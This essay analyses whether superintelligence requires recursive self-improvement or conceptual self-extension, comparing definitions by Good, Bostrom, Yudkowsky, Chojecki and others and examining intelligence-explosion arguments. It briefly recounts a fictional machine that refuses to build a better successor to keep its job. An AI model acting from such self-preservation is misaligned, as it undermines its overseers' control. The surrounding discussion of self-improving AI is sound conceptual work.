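# Does superintelligence require recursive self-improvement or the ability to extend one's own concepts?

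## What is being asked?

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all intellectual domains. Since the 1960s, people discussing artificial intelligence have linked superintelligence with the idea that a clever enough machine would repeatedly improve itself or build better machines. Some writers now add that a superintelligence would keep expanding its own set of concepts. Whether superintelligence requires either process depends partly on facts about machines and partly on what the word means, and it is easy to confuse the two issues.

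Two hypothetical machines illustrate the question. The finished machine outperforms every human expert at every intellectual task anyone sets it. It drafts better contracts than the best lawyers, finds proofs that number theorists have missed and designs sounder bridges than engineers do, but it never changes. The growing machine starts out about as able as a good undergraduate, but it keeps expanding what it can think about, and each year it works with ideas it could not have stated the year before. Which of them is superintelligent?

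A performance definition of superintelligence concerns only what a system can do. Someone who holds one will call the finished machine superintelligent, and will add the growing machine only if it one day overtakes the experts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's working definition, which Fitch puts to him in an interview in *Letter from Utopia*, is of this type. A process definition also requires a certain inner process, such as self-improvement or the making of new concepts. Someone who holds this kind may feel that a mind incapable of growth lacks what makes intelligence impressive, and will not call the finished machine superintelligent however well it scores.

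### What stays fixed in a language model

"Never changes" needs a careful definition when applied to existing AI systems. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network. It is a very long calculation that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. The numbers inside the calculation are called weights. During training, a computer runs the network on enormous quantities of text, compares its predictions with what came next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers later train the model on examples of good answers and reward it for solving problems. After training, the weights usually stay fixed while people use the model. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, calls the resulting systems "frozen-parameter models", parameters being another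 word for weights.

A frozen model can still handle things that were not in its training by using its context, which is the text and data it can take into account while it produces its next output. For example, it can play a card game that someone made up this morning if the rules are in its context, but it can't play in a new conversation without them. External memory, meaning notes, files or databases outside the model that it can write to and read later, lets the model save the rules today and bring them back into its context tomorrow. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) use "harness" for everything that organises the model's work, including its memory, tools and workflows, and they count the model and harness together as the agent.

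An agent can therefore get better at its job while its model's weights stay the same. It may accumulate notes, a programmer may connect it to a calculator, or it may get more computing time to reason before it answers. Two people who disagree about whether a released AI system "learns" may only disagree about whether the system is the model alone or the whole agent.

A persistent internal trajectory is a lasting record of a system's earlier development, kept inside the system and shaping what it does later, so this term also depends on where the system's edge is. A mathematician who has spent five years on a failed proof still has hunches about which approaches are hopeless. A model that works through the same proof in the morning has nothing left of it by the afternoon, except any notes the harness saved, which are outside the model. An Alignment Forum essay, *a strong mind continues its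 trajectory of creativity*, argues that a very strong mind got strong by accumulating novelty and cannot easily operate without accumulating more. One commenter replied that present-day networks seem to do a lot of reasoning that is then thrown away. The weights are an awkward case because they hold the results of training and shape everything the model does, but are hardly an account of how it got there.

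### Changing, improving, and getting better at improving

Self-modification is when a system changes its own code, weights, goals or tests of success. The change need not improve anything or happen more than once. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of a virus that alters the appearance of its code to evade detection software, without changing what the underlying algorithm does.

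A program can improve itself without changing how it finds improvements. For example, it can generate variants of its own settings, test them against a fixed measure and keep the best one, but the gains soon shrink. Applying an improver to itself does not necessarily help. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain.

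In recursive self-improvement, each gain makes the system, or its successor, better at producing further gains. On Yampolskiy's account, engineering a faster type of memory could qualify, but buying more memory chips does not. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly requires that a change the system keeps alter how it makes the next improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a criterion that is closer to a measurement. There, a system achieves a "recursive gain" if it contributes to a successor for which the next improvement of similar size takes less effort, or for which the same resources buy a bigger one. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue down a line of systems.

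*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) uses a looser definition, which requires only that an AI system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised version for later work and later improvement. The paper treats the possibility that the revised version will be better at making improvements as the idea's appeal, but not as a requirement. An AI system that did what the compiler does would meet this definition but not the stricter one, so a report that someone has achieved recursive self-improvement means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

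A successor is a new system that an earlier system designs or helps to build. A model that writes training code for next year's model has helped to build a successor, even though its own weights haven't changed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that recursive improvement can happen through an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, without any single program rewriting itself. Even the finished machine could take part in that, if "self" includes its successors. Yampolskiy found the word "self" troublesome and suggested "recursive source-code improvement" instead.

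### Three depths of change

Suppose a hospital has a program that sorts fevers by temperature, duration and season.

A system may learn facts using a fixed set of concepts. For example, one that describes fevers only by temperature, duration and season may find that ten-day fevers peak in August. However many such facts it collects, it can still only ask questions about those three properties.

The program may add a concept. From the pattern of cases, it forms the concept of a carrier, something that takes an illness from one patient to another. It can then investigate which fevers share a carrier, a question it previously had no way to represent.

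The program may instead change how it learns. Until now it has looked for patterns in old records. It rewrites its own procedure so that it proposes trials, such as draining one pond and leaving another, and learns from the results. It may know nothing new on the day of the rewrite, but from then on it will learn different facts and concepts than it would have before.

The line between a fact and a concept is not sharp. If the program already had the concepts "insect", "bite" and "illness", a sceptic could say that "carrier" merely recombines them. Much of the later argument depends on whether that objection has any merit.

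The depth of a change also doesn't depend on where it happens. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, sort self-changing systems by the layer that changes: prompt and context, then memory and skills, then weights, then the code around the model. They describe the layers as escalating, but a change at a later layer isn't necessarily deeper. A change to the weights may teach a model only about August fevers, while a page of notes in external memory may contain the idea of a carrier.

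How long a change lasts is another separate question. Liu and colleagues observe that when a model criticises and rewrites its own draft, the answer may improve while the system that produced it stays the same. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes changes that end with the episode, changes that carry over into later sessions, and changes to the procedure that generates and evaluates later changes. It also warns that the dimensions it uses to classify changes, including persistence, are not levels of intelligence.

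Epistemic self-extension, or self-extension for short, means that a system expands its own concepts, representations or methods of inquiry so that it can ask and answer questions it could not ask before. The fever program extends itself when it forms the concept of a carrier, and again when it starts using trials. The term is not established, but two published ideas come closest to it.

Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) argue in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* that a learner with a fixed purpose can refine the distinctions it already draws but cannot generate new ones. They want a system capable of "semantic self-extension", which would turn whatever it cannot resolve into new distinctions, questions, representations and purposes. Epistemic self-extension is more modest because it doesn't require new purposes. The fever program, for example, can acquire the idea of a carrier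 and go on sorting fevers.

The other is open-endedness. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) calls a system open-ended if it produces a sequence of things that stay both novel to an observer and learnable by that observer. For example, a student of aerospace engineering might find a system's aircraft designs new and learn from them, while a mouse may find them new but learn nothing. The definition doesn't cover what happens inside the system. A machine might surprise and teach people for years using only concepts it had from the start, or it might form a new concept that never shows in anything it makes.

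### Four claims in one phrase

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) records two public uses of the phrase "self-improving superintelligence". The company Recursive advertises that it is building a safe one. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and posted that the two companies were "racing straight to" it. The phrase leaves unclear how "self-improving" relates to "superintelligence", and there are at least four possibilities.

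Self-improvement might be part of the meaning of superintelligence. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026) makes a similar claim about self-modification, calling it "essential to what ASI [artificial superintelligence] is". If that is right, a machine that cannot modify itself is not superintelligent, whatever else it can do. No experiment could settle the matter, because the dispute is over which definition picks out the thing worth naming. Even a computer virus can modify itself, though, so an argument for including self-modification in the definition is not yet an argument for including self-improvement.

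A different claim is that any superintelligence would be able to improve itself, whether or not it ever did. The statistician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines, because designing machines is one of those activities. The finished machine is not a counterexample to this claim. It outperforms every expert, including AI researchers, and may have stayed the same only because nobody gave it the computers, permission or instruction to try improving itself.

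A third reading is that nobody will reach superintelligence except through recursive self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues list recursive self-improvement as one of four pathways, alongside larger scale, new kinds of algorithm and large groups of cooperating agents, and they expect progress on several at once. The claim would be false if anyone reached superintelligence another way. It could still be true if the superintelligent machine no longer improved at all, since developers might have reached it through a long chain of successors and then frozen the last one.

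Finally, people treat self-improvement as a sign that superintelligence is near. A sign need not be part of what superintelligence means or a cause of it, but it has to be reliable. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason to question that reliability. In its model, improvement begins to feed on itself when an advance in AI's research ability adds enough to future research productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. That point does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence, so if the model is right, the loop could start in a system well short of human experts, or fail to start in one well beyond them. It also matters which kind of self-improvement people have observed. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish AI that assists AI research, AI whose improvements strengthen that assistance, and a research process autonomous enough to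 sustain recursive improvement. Evidence that AI assists research does not establish either of the other two.

Each of these claims has a counterpart about self-extension, and one can be true while the other is false. A machine might have to form a concept no physicist has had in order to outperform them all, yet be no better at forming concepts afterwards. Another might build faster and better successors for many generations using only ideas already in the textbooks.

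## Which definitions of superintelligence mention self-improvement?

Most published definitions of superintelligence don't mention self-improvement, though they should if it is part of what the word means. They compare a system's abilities with those of people, and self-improvement appears a sentence or a chapter later, as something such a system could do. Two recent papers include an inner process in the definition, but only one of them requires improvement. Another paper claims that writers on the subject have long treated self-modification as essential.

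### Good and Bostrom

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The definition doesn't mention self-improvement. Good infers in the next sentence that such a machine could design better machines. Good also mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good treats the refusal as a practical difficulty, which the machine could get round by acquiring new equipment, and doesn't suggest that a machine that refused would not be ultraintelligent.

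Good's definition doesn't mention memory either. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, to learn from experience much as a child does, and to need some physical form of memory. Good thought that finding the right statement quickly would be harder than storing it, since a machine of the early 1960s could already hold as many statements as a person learns in a lifetime, which is at most ten million. These are predictions about how engineers would build the machine, so one that surpassed everybody by some other design would still fit the definition.

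Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills, wisdom and creative work in science among these fields. The definition leaves open whether the intellect is conscious, and whether it runs on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. It excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person can, but Bostrom held that they are not intellects, and that a human brain does much better than they do in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

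Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, uses a looser definition than the 1998 one. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes the book's preliminary definition, which covers intellects that far outperform today's best human minds in "many very general cognitive domains", and notes that Bostrom concedes it is vague. Wilks explains that the definition needs the "many domains" because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. But "many" is weaker than the 1998 definition's "practically every", so a machine that was superb at science, law and strategy but could not learn a new job over six months would meet the 2014 definition more easily.

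### Speed, collective and quality

The 2014 book also distinguishes between speed, collective and quality superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains (EA Forum wiki). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*). *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, explains the quality form by analogy with the difference between people and other animals. Such a system could carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice can't.

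None of the three has to improve itself. A collective superintelligence can get better because someone adds members or organises them better, even if no member changes.

The speed form seems to presuppose memory, though. A typical person's mind running a thousand times faster than normal would do a thousand years of thinking in one year. That is enough to master medicine, law and several branches of mathematics, provided that the mind retains what it learns from one day to the next. Without memory, it would keep repeating its first day of study. A typical human mind can learn over years, so a system that could not would fail to do everything a typical human mind can do.

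Bostrom brings in self-improvement, or at least the building of successors, when he compares what his three forms of superintelligence can achieve. *Superintelligence 5* separates a system's direct reach, the tasks it is good at itself, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could do by first creating another kind of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence might be poor at a problem that needs a different quality of thought, but it could work on building a quality superintelligence to solve it. Since each form could eventually lead to the others, all three have the same indirect reach. A speed superintelligence that never built another form would still be a speed superintelligence, but it would get less done.

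The Alignment Forum's page *Superintelligence*, edited by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala, also leaves self-modification out of its definition. It quotes Bostrom's early wording and then lists advantages that would help an AI become superintelligent, including better hardware, the ability to reproduce and the ability to edit its own code. It also allows for superintelligence that starts from human beings, through brain emulation, genetic engineering or drugs.

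Repeated self-improvement is part of the definition of a related term, "intelligence explosion". The LessWrong Wiki defines this as a process in which an agent improves the processes that produce its intelligence and creates a successor that does the same, and so on up to some limit. Some people who feel that self-improvement is part of what "superintelligence" means may be confusing the two terms.

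### Grading one domain at a time

In *Superintelligent*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defines a superintelligence as a machine that is strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. He grades performance separately in each class of problems. A machine is strongly superhuman if it beats everyone by a significant margin, and optimal if nothing could do better. The definition includes the optimal grade because in some games, like tic-tac-toe, a careful human can always force a draw. The lower grades are weakly superhuman (beats everyone most of the time and most people all of the time), par-human (does about as well as most people), and subhuman (does worse than most people).

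Yudkowsky adds two conditions that almost any superintelligence should meet. The first is that no person or group should be able to find a predictable error in its estimates. For example, it may not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in the Sun, but nobody should be able to say that its estimate will be 10% too low. The second is that nobody should be able to think of a plan that would serve its goals better than the one it is following. This condition supposes that the system has goals, and Yudkowsky says that calling something superintelligent will "usually imply" a set of properties of advanced agents. He mentions self-improvement less strongly, saying that someone who talks about a superintelligence is probably supposing either that an intelligence explosion has happened or that a long period of progress has approached its limit.

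This definition is harder to meet than Good's or Bostrom's early one because it compares the machine with groups. A machine might know more physics than any physicist and still make mistakes that the profession as a whole would catch.

Other schemes grade artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth and competence of a person. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) describes two of them. "Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues, separates how many domains a system covers from how well it performs relative to people. Chojecki criticizes frameworks of this type for often omitting the rate at which a system improves itself. A 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues compares an AI with well-educated adults on abilities taken from a psychological theory of human cognition. These include working memory and long-term storage and retrieval,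 and strength elsewhere cannot hide a severe weakness in either. On this view, if a superintelligence must first be an AGI, it would need a good memory, a condition that neither Good nor Bostrom states.

### A level that requires continued improvement

Chojecki's definition of superintelligence includes self-improvement. The autonomous AI (AAI) scale runs from AAI-0, fixed automation, to AAI-4, "full AGI", and AAI-5, superintelligence. A system gets ten scores between 0 and 1 for qualities such as planning, memory, self-revision and cost-effectiveness. A weighted geometric mean combines the scores into one index, so a zero for self-revision, or for any other quality, makes the whole index zero.

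To reach AAI-5, a system must first beat groups of human experts, or the best existing automated systems, on every family of tasks in a test battery. For each family $F_i$, Chojecki defines a superhuman margin:

$$m(F_i) = \frac{q_A(F_i) - q_H(F_i)}{\sigma_\Delta(F_i)}$$

Here $q_A$ and $q_H$ are the average quality scores of the agent and the experts, and $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard error of the difference between them. The coverage $\Gamma$ is the fraction of families in which the margin reaches a threshold $\zeta$, for which Chojecki suggests a value of 2:

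$$\Gamma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\{m(F_i) \geq \zeta\}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 for a family that reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. AAI-5 requires coverage of at least 0.95 and also requires every family to reach the threshold. The second condition makes the first redundant, as Chojecki acknowledges.

An agent can reach a superhuman margin of 2 with a very small average lead over experts if there are enough tasks, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. If the difference between agent and experts has a standard deviation of 0.1 across tasks, the agent needs an average lead of 0.04 with 25 tasks (a standard error of 0.02), but only 0.002 with 10,000 tasks (a standard error of 0.001). A margin of 2 is good evidence that the agent is better, but Good's "far surpass" and Bostrom's "much smarter" are about how much better it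 is.

The conditions on self-improvement are based on how much capability a system gains per unit of resources it spends on itself. Because raw scores bunch together near 1, Chojecki first converts them to another scale, such as log odds. On that scale, the rate of gain must not fall in at least 80% of task families, and may fall only slightly in the rest. For example, a system passes if it spends the same amount three times and its score rises from 50% to 73%, then 88%, then 95%, because each step adds about 1 to the log odds and the rate of gain is constant. AAI-5 therefore requires self-improvement to continue, but it doesn't require each gain to reduce the resources needed for the next.

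A system that never improves would meet this condition as written, since a rate of gain that stays at zero isn't falling, but other AAI-5 conditions exclude it. AAI-5 requires a high rate of "innovation", which counts the new tools a system has successfully integrated and the useful revisions it has made to itself. It also requires an overall index well above the AAI-4 level, and a system that makes no revisions to itself has an index of zero because it scores zero for self-revision.

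A revision can be a change to the model, the policy or the workflow. In Chojecki's example, an agent adds a new search index, which need not change the model's weights. Its score on held-out tasks rises from 0.78 to 0.84, while a frozen control's score rises from 0.78 to 0.80. The agent gets credit for the difference between the two gains, 0.04, which Chojecki reduces to 0.036 because people did a little of the work. The memory score depends on how slowly performance decays over days and whether the system can retrieve facts it has logged, regardless of where it stores them.

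Chojecki also proves a theorem under which an AAI-3 agent, or "baby AGI", reaches AAI-5 after spending finite resources. The proof assumes that every score below its threshold and every margin below $\zeta$ keeps rising by at least some minimum amount per unit spent. For example, a margin that starts at 0 and gains at least 0.1 per unit will reach 2 within 20 units. The conclusion follows easily from those assumptions, but the theorem gives no reason to think that real agents would satisfy them. Chojecki's introduction also uses a simpler meaning of superintelligence, "better than humans at any task", which doesn't mention self-improvement. The theorem is more interesting with that meaning, because it then connects self-improvement to something defined without it.

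### A definition without any tasks

In *Emergence of Superintelligence from Collective Near-Critical Dynamics in Reentrant Neural Fields*, Chae (2026) defines superintelligence by the "organization of internal dynamics", without reference to performance. Chae argues that human intelligence is more than a faster version of what other primates have, because language and social organisation came with a reorganisation of thought, and that superintelligence should be a comparable break. Bostrom draws much the same analogy for quality superintelligence, but he still identifies it by its ability to do intellectual tasks that people can't.

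Chae models a mind as $N$ numbers that change over time. One influence pulls the overall level of activity back to a set value, and another keeps the activity circulating. The effect is like a marble in a circular gutter. If someone pushes it up the side, it soon rolls back, but if they push it along the gutter, it stays where they pushed it. Chae considers small disturbances in every direction and the rate $\lambda$ at which each dies away. The "slow-mode weight" is the fraction of directions in which the rate is below a small cutoff $\lambda_c$:

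$$W_{\text{slow}}(\lambda_c) = \int_0^{\lambda_c} \rho(\lambda)\, d\lambda$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of rates, averaged over the path the system takes. A system is superintelligent, on this definition, if the fraction stays substantial as $N$ grows without limit, while the overall level of activity remains under tight control.

In Chae's simulations, with a cutoff of 0.02, the fraction soon exceeds 99%. Much of this result comes from geometry. In higher dimensions the gutter becomes the surface of a sphere, and all directions but one run along it. With $N = 240$, that is 239 of the 240 directions. The simulated system also does no cognitive tasks, such as proving theorems or answering questions, yet it meets the criterion for superintelligence. That is hard to accept if the word is supposed to mean something that can outthink people. Chae restricts the criterion to cognitive systems,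 but then something else has to show that a system is cognitive, and its performance on tasks is the obvious candidate.

This definition doesn't require self-improvement either, since the equation governing the simulated system stays the same throughout. The definition requires something closer to memory, because a slow direction is one in which the effect of an earlier disturbance lingers. Chae says that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, do not generally reach the superintelligent phase, because they recompute their internal representations for each input.

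### Is self-modification "routinely" part of the meaning?

Perrier's paper *Deconstructing Superintelligence* opens by stating that self-modification is "routinely treated as constitutive of artificial superintelligence". The paper cites Good, the philosopher David Chalmers, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and two papers by Yampolskiy for the claim that self-modification is essential to what superintelligence is.

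Good defines the machine by its performance and infers that it could design better machines. Chalmers argues in stages that AI could match human intelligence, then surpass it, then dominate it completely. His argument is about how superintelligence might come about. The works by Schmidhuber and Yampolskiy are about self-improving software, and a theory of such software need not be a theory of what makes something superintelligent.

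As a second reason, *Deconstructing Superintelligence* later says that people commonly take superintelligence to include "maximal adaptivity", and that a maximally adaptive system must be able to modify every component of itself, including the parts with which it represents itself. It again cites Good, along with the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. But Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes Good's definition and says that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". A system could be superhuman at every task without being able to alter every part of itself.

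"Routinely" is therefore too strong. Good and Vinge expected superhuman machines to lead to better machines, and the AAI-5 definition requires self-revision, but the best-known definitions don't. The paper's formal argument about identity would still apply to any system that could modify itself so thoroughly, whatever it was called.

The table sets the definitions side by side. "Not stated" means that the definition itself is silent, even if its author expected the feature.

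| Definition | Breadth | Margin over humans | Self-improvement | Memory | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | All intellectual activities | Far surpasses any individual | Not stated; inferred as a possibility | Not stated; expected in the design | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Practically every field | Much smarter than the best human brains | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 2014, as quoted by Wilks | Many very general cognitive domains | Greatly outperforms the best current minds | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
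| Speed form | Whatever a typical human mind can do | Much faster | Not stated | Not stated, but long-term learning needs it | Not stated |
| Collective form | Many very general domains | Vastly outstrips any current cognitive system | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Quality form | Includes tasks people can't do in practice | Qualitatively much more intelligent | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
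| Yudkowsky | Every cognitive domain | Significantly better than all humans, or optimal | Not stated; one possible history | Not stated | Usually implied |
| AAI-5 (Chojecki) | Every task family in the battery | Statistically reliable lead over expert groups | Required, but may be in tools or workflow | Scored, wherever it is kept | Scored as autonomy |
| Chae | None | None | Not required | Long-lasting internal states | Not stated |
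| *Deconstructing Superintelligence* | "Maximal generality" | None | Self-modification required, improvement not | Not stated | Not stated |

### Which definitions include a machine with fixed weights?

Suppose the finished machine, which beats every expert but never changes, is a transformer with frozen weights, and that it comes in two versions. The bare version keeps nothing from one task to the next. The equipped version has the same weights plus a harness that lets it keep notes, write new tools for itself and reorganise its work.

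Good's definition, both of Bostrom's general ones and Yudkowsky's include the bare machine, provided that it outperforms people at everything. That condition is more demanding than it looks, because learning is an intellectual activity too. Someone might ask the machine to work in a laboratory for five years and become an expert on instruments that nobody has built yet. A human scientist would do this by remembering what happened each day. If the machine started each day knowing no more about the instruments than it did on the first, the scientist would eventually overtake it, so it wouldn't outperform every expert. But it would still qualify if it could work out in an hour, from the instruments' manuals and readings, everything the scientist had learned in five years. These definitions don't mention memory, but a broad enough set of tasks may require it.

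Of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, such a machine would be a speed superintelligence if it only did ordinary human thinking very fast, and a quality superintelligence if it solved problems beyond any human mind.

Chae's definition probably excludes both versions, because they are transformers and a notebook doesn't change how a transformer processes its input. Another kind of network with fixed weights might meet the definition, even if it were worse at arithmetic than a schoolchild. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* excludes both versions because it requires a superintelligent system to be able to modify every part of itself, and neither can modify its weights.

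The bare machine fails AAI-5 because it never revises itself, but the equipped one can pass with the same weights if it improves its tools and workflow often enough and meets the other conditions.

Because AAI-5 requires continued improvement, the equipped machine would no longer count as superintelligent if it came to do every task as well as anything could. It would have no useful revisions left to make, so its self-revision score would fall to zero. On Yudkowsky's scale, the same machine would get the highest grade, optimal in every domain.

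## Does superintelligence require recursive self-improvement?

Even if the definition of "superintelligence" doesn't include self-improvement, the two might always occur together. Any machine that outperformed people at everything might be able to build a better one. It may also be that people can create such a machine only through a series of AI systems that build their own successors. Good's 1965 inference concerns only what a superintelligence could do once it existed, although people often cite it as an account of how one would come about.

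### What Good's argument establishes

Good wrote the inference in two sentences and left out a step about who built the machine. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplies it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
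4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine.
5. So that machine can design a machine better than itself.

Without step 4, the machine might be a better designer than any person and still produce nothing as good as itself.

Step 4 also exposes a gap. Good compares the machine with any one person, but a large team would design it, drawing on decades of other people's research. If a thousand engineers built the machine, it could be a better engineer than each of them but worse than all of them together, and then step 5 wouldn't follow. Running a thousand copies of the machine would close the gap if the copies cooperated at least as well as the engineers did. A definition like Yudkowsky's avoids the gap by comparing the machine with groups as well as individuals.

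Where the argument works, it shows that the machine could design a better successor. This doesn't require the ability to rewrite itself, since even the finished machine could build a successor without changing. Good had this sort of succession in mind, and predicted that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines.

A machine may also have the ability and never use it. Chalmers calls the things that stop an intelligent system from exercising its capacity to create others "defeaters", and lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He admits that a shortage of resources is harder to classify, because it could either block the capacity or mean that the system never had it. For example, a machine that knows how to make its successor's chips but has no factory can design the successor but can't build it. Good's premise covers only the design, since physically building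 a chip factory is not an intellectual activity.

The best-known argument for an intelligence explosion also implies that the first superintelligence does not come from self-improvement, because people build it in step 4. The explosion starts only after that superintelligence exists.

### From one successor to a long line

Chalmers puts recursive self-improvement earlier. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Self-improvement is involved only in the step from AI+ to AI++.

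People get from AI to AI+ by extending the method that produced the AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since reproducing more successfully doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation, which simulates a particular brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, has a similar limit, because making an accurate simulation more accurate adds no intelligence. Machine learning looks extendible, since people can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

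From AI+ onwards, each machine designs the next. Chalmers's argument depends on the proportionality thesis, that a gain in a designer's intelligence always brings a matching gain in its ability to design intelligent machines. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence. Starting from human level, it takes 49 generations to get there, because $1.1^{49} \approx 107$. But the gains might shrink, so that a 10% increase leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, which Chalmers gives as one way the thesis could fail. Every machine could then still build a better one, but none would be more than about 21% above the starting level, far short of superintelligence.

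The thesis could also fail because intelligence and design ability might not increase together. Chalmers answers that the argument needs only some ability, such as programming, that helps create systems with more of that ability, and that the abilities people care about must increase along with it. Intelligence doesn't have to be a single quantity. This makes the argument more general but leaves a factual question open, since each generation of systems might program better than the last without getting any better at diplomacy.

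Bostrom's claim that speed, collective and quality superintelligences could each eventually build the other two is also about ability. For the speed form, it assumes that ordinary human thought, given enough time, can produce a better kind of thought. The engineer John Storrs Hall gives a reason to doubt this in *Self-improving AI* (2007), where he observes that chimpanzees could work on AI forever without producing one as clever as a chimpanzee. Running a chimpanzee's mind a thousand times faster wouldn't help. Hall wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would take off. If so, a fast enough copy of an average human mind would meet Bostrom's definition of a speed superintelligence but be unable to build a quality superintelligence.

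### Could people get there without the machine's help?

The simplest argument that superintelligence requires recursive self-improvement defeats itself if taken strictly. It holds that people can't design anything cleverer than themselves, so they will need a cleverer machine to do it for them. But if no designer can build something cleverer than itself, people can at best build a machine as clever as they are, and that machine can't build a cleverer one either. Yampolskiy reports a "Catch 22" of this kind, the view that recursive self-improvement needs more than human capability to get started. He says the field's fundamental open problem is whether any system can intentionally invent a more capable one.

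Hall's worry is narrower. Critics of self-improving AI used the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the belief that a machine could improve itself without limit. They could point to decades of disappointments, including Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko, which appeared to learn well and then stalled. Hall adds that a machine that can build its equal can't necessarily improve without limit, so human-level machines might only ever build more human-level machines.

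He nevertheless thought unlimited improvement was possible, because the scientific community seems to have no limit on what it can learn, even though each scientist does. He concluded that such improvement would require a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and so would come more slowly than people feared. Hall also expected the early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. That forecast now looks wrong, since AI already helps write code for new AI systems, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of self-improvement.

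Evolution is the clearest counterexample to the strict principle. As Chalmers points out, it produced human intelligence without any intelligence or foresight. Training a neural network is similar in that engineers choose a procedure and a measure of success without knowing what the network will learn. For example, someone can design a chess program this way without being good at chess.

There is still a weaker argument that recursive self-improvement is necessary. People might build systems slightly above human level on their own and then run short of ideas, time or money, so that only machines could do the research needed to go further. How plausible this is depends on how far the other routes lead.

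**Larger training runs.** Developers can use the same methods with more data and compute, but the returns are poor. In the usual "scaling laws", a model's error falls as a power of its training compute. If the exponent were one tenth, halving the error would take $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as much compute. Ord doubts that even unlimited compute would be enough on its own for skills whose results no algorithm can cleanly grade.

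**Search.** A computer can generate candidate programs and keep the ones that pass a test. Yampolskiy describes the extreme version, which checks every possible program up to some length and selects one that it can prove to be an improvement. It would find a better program if there is one, but nobody could run it in practice because there are $2^{1000}$ strings of just a thousand bits. Artificial evolution tests far fewer candidates and may miss the good ones.

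**Brain emulation and faster chips.** An accurate emulation of an ordinary person is only as intelligent as that person, but it can run on faster hardware. Hall calculated that if chips became a thousand times faster over ten years, a human-level AI that never improved itself could read a book in one second, take a college course in ten minutes, and produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. This assumes that computing power for a given price doubles every year. If it doubled every two years, the speed-up would take twenty years. Either way, chip engineers would have turned the AI into a speed superintelligence without the AI designing anything. This is the best single argument that superintelligence, at least of this kind, does not require recursive self-improvement.

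**Collectives.** Once a human-level AI exists, its owners can run many copies. Hall argues that anyone who can build such an AI can also build a machine that emulates the scientific community, which already learns things no individual could.

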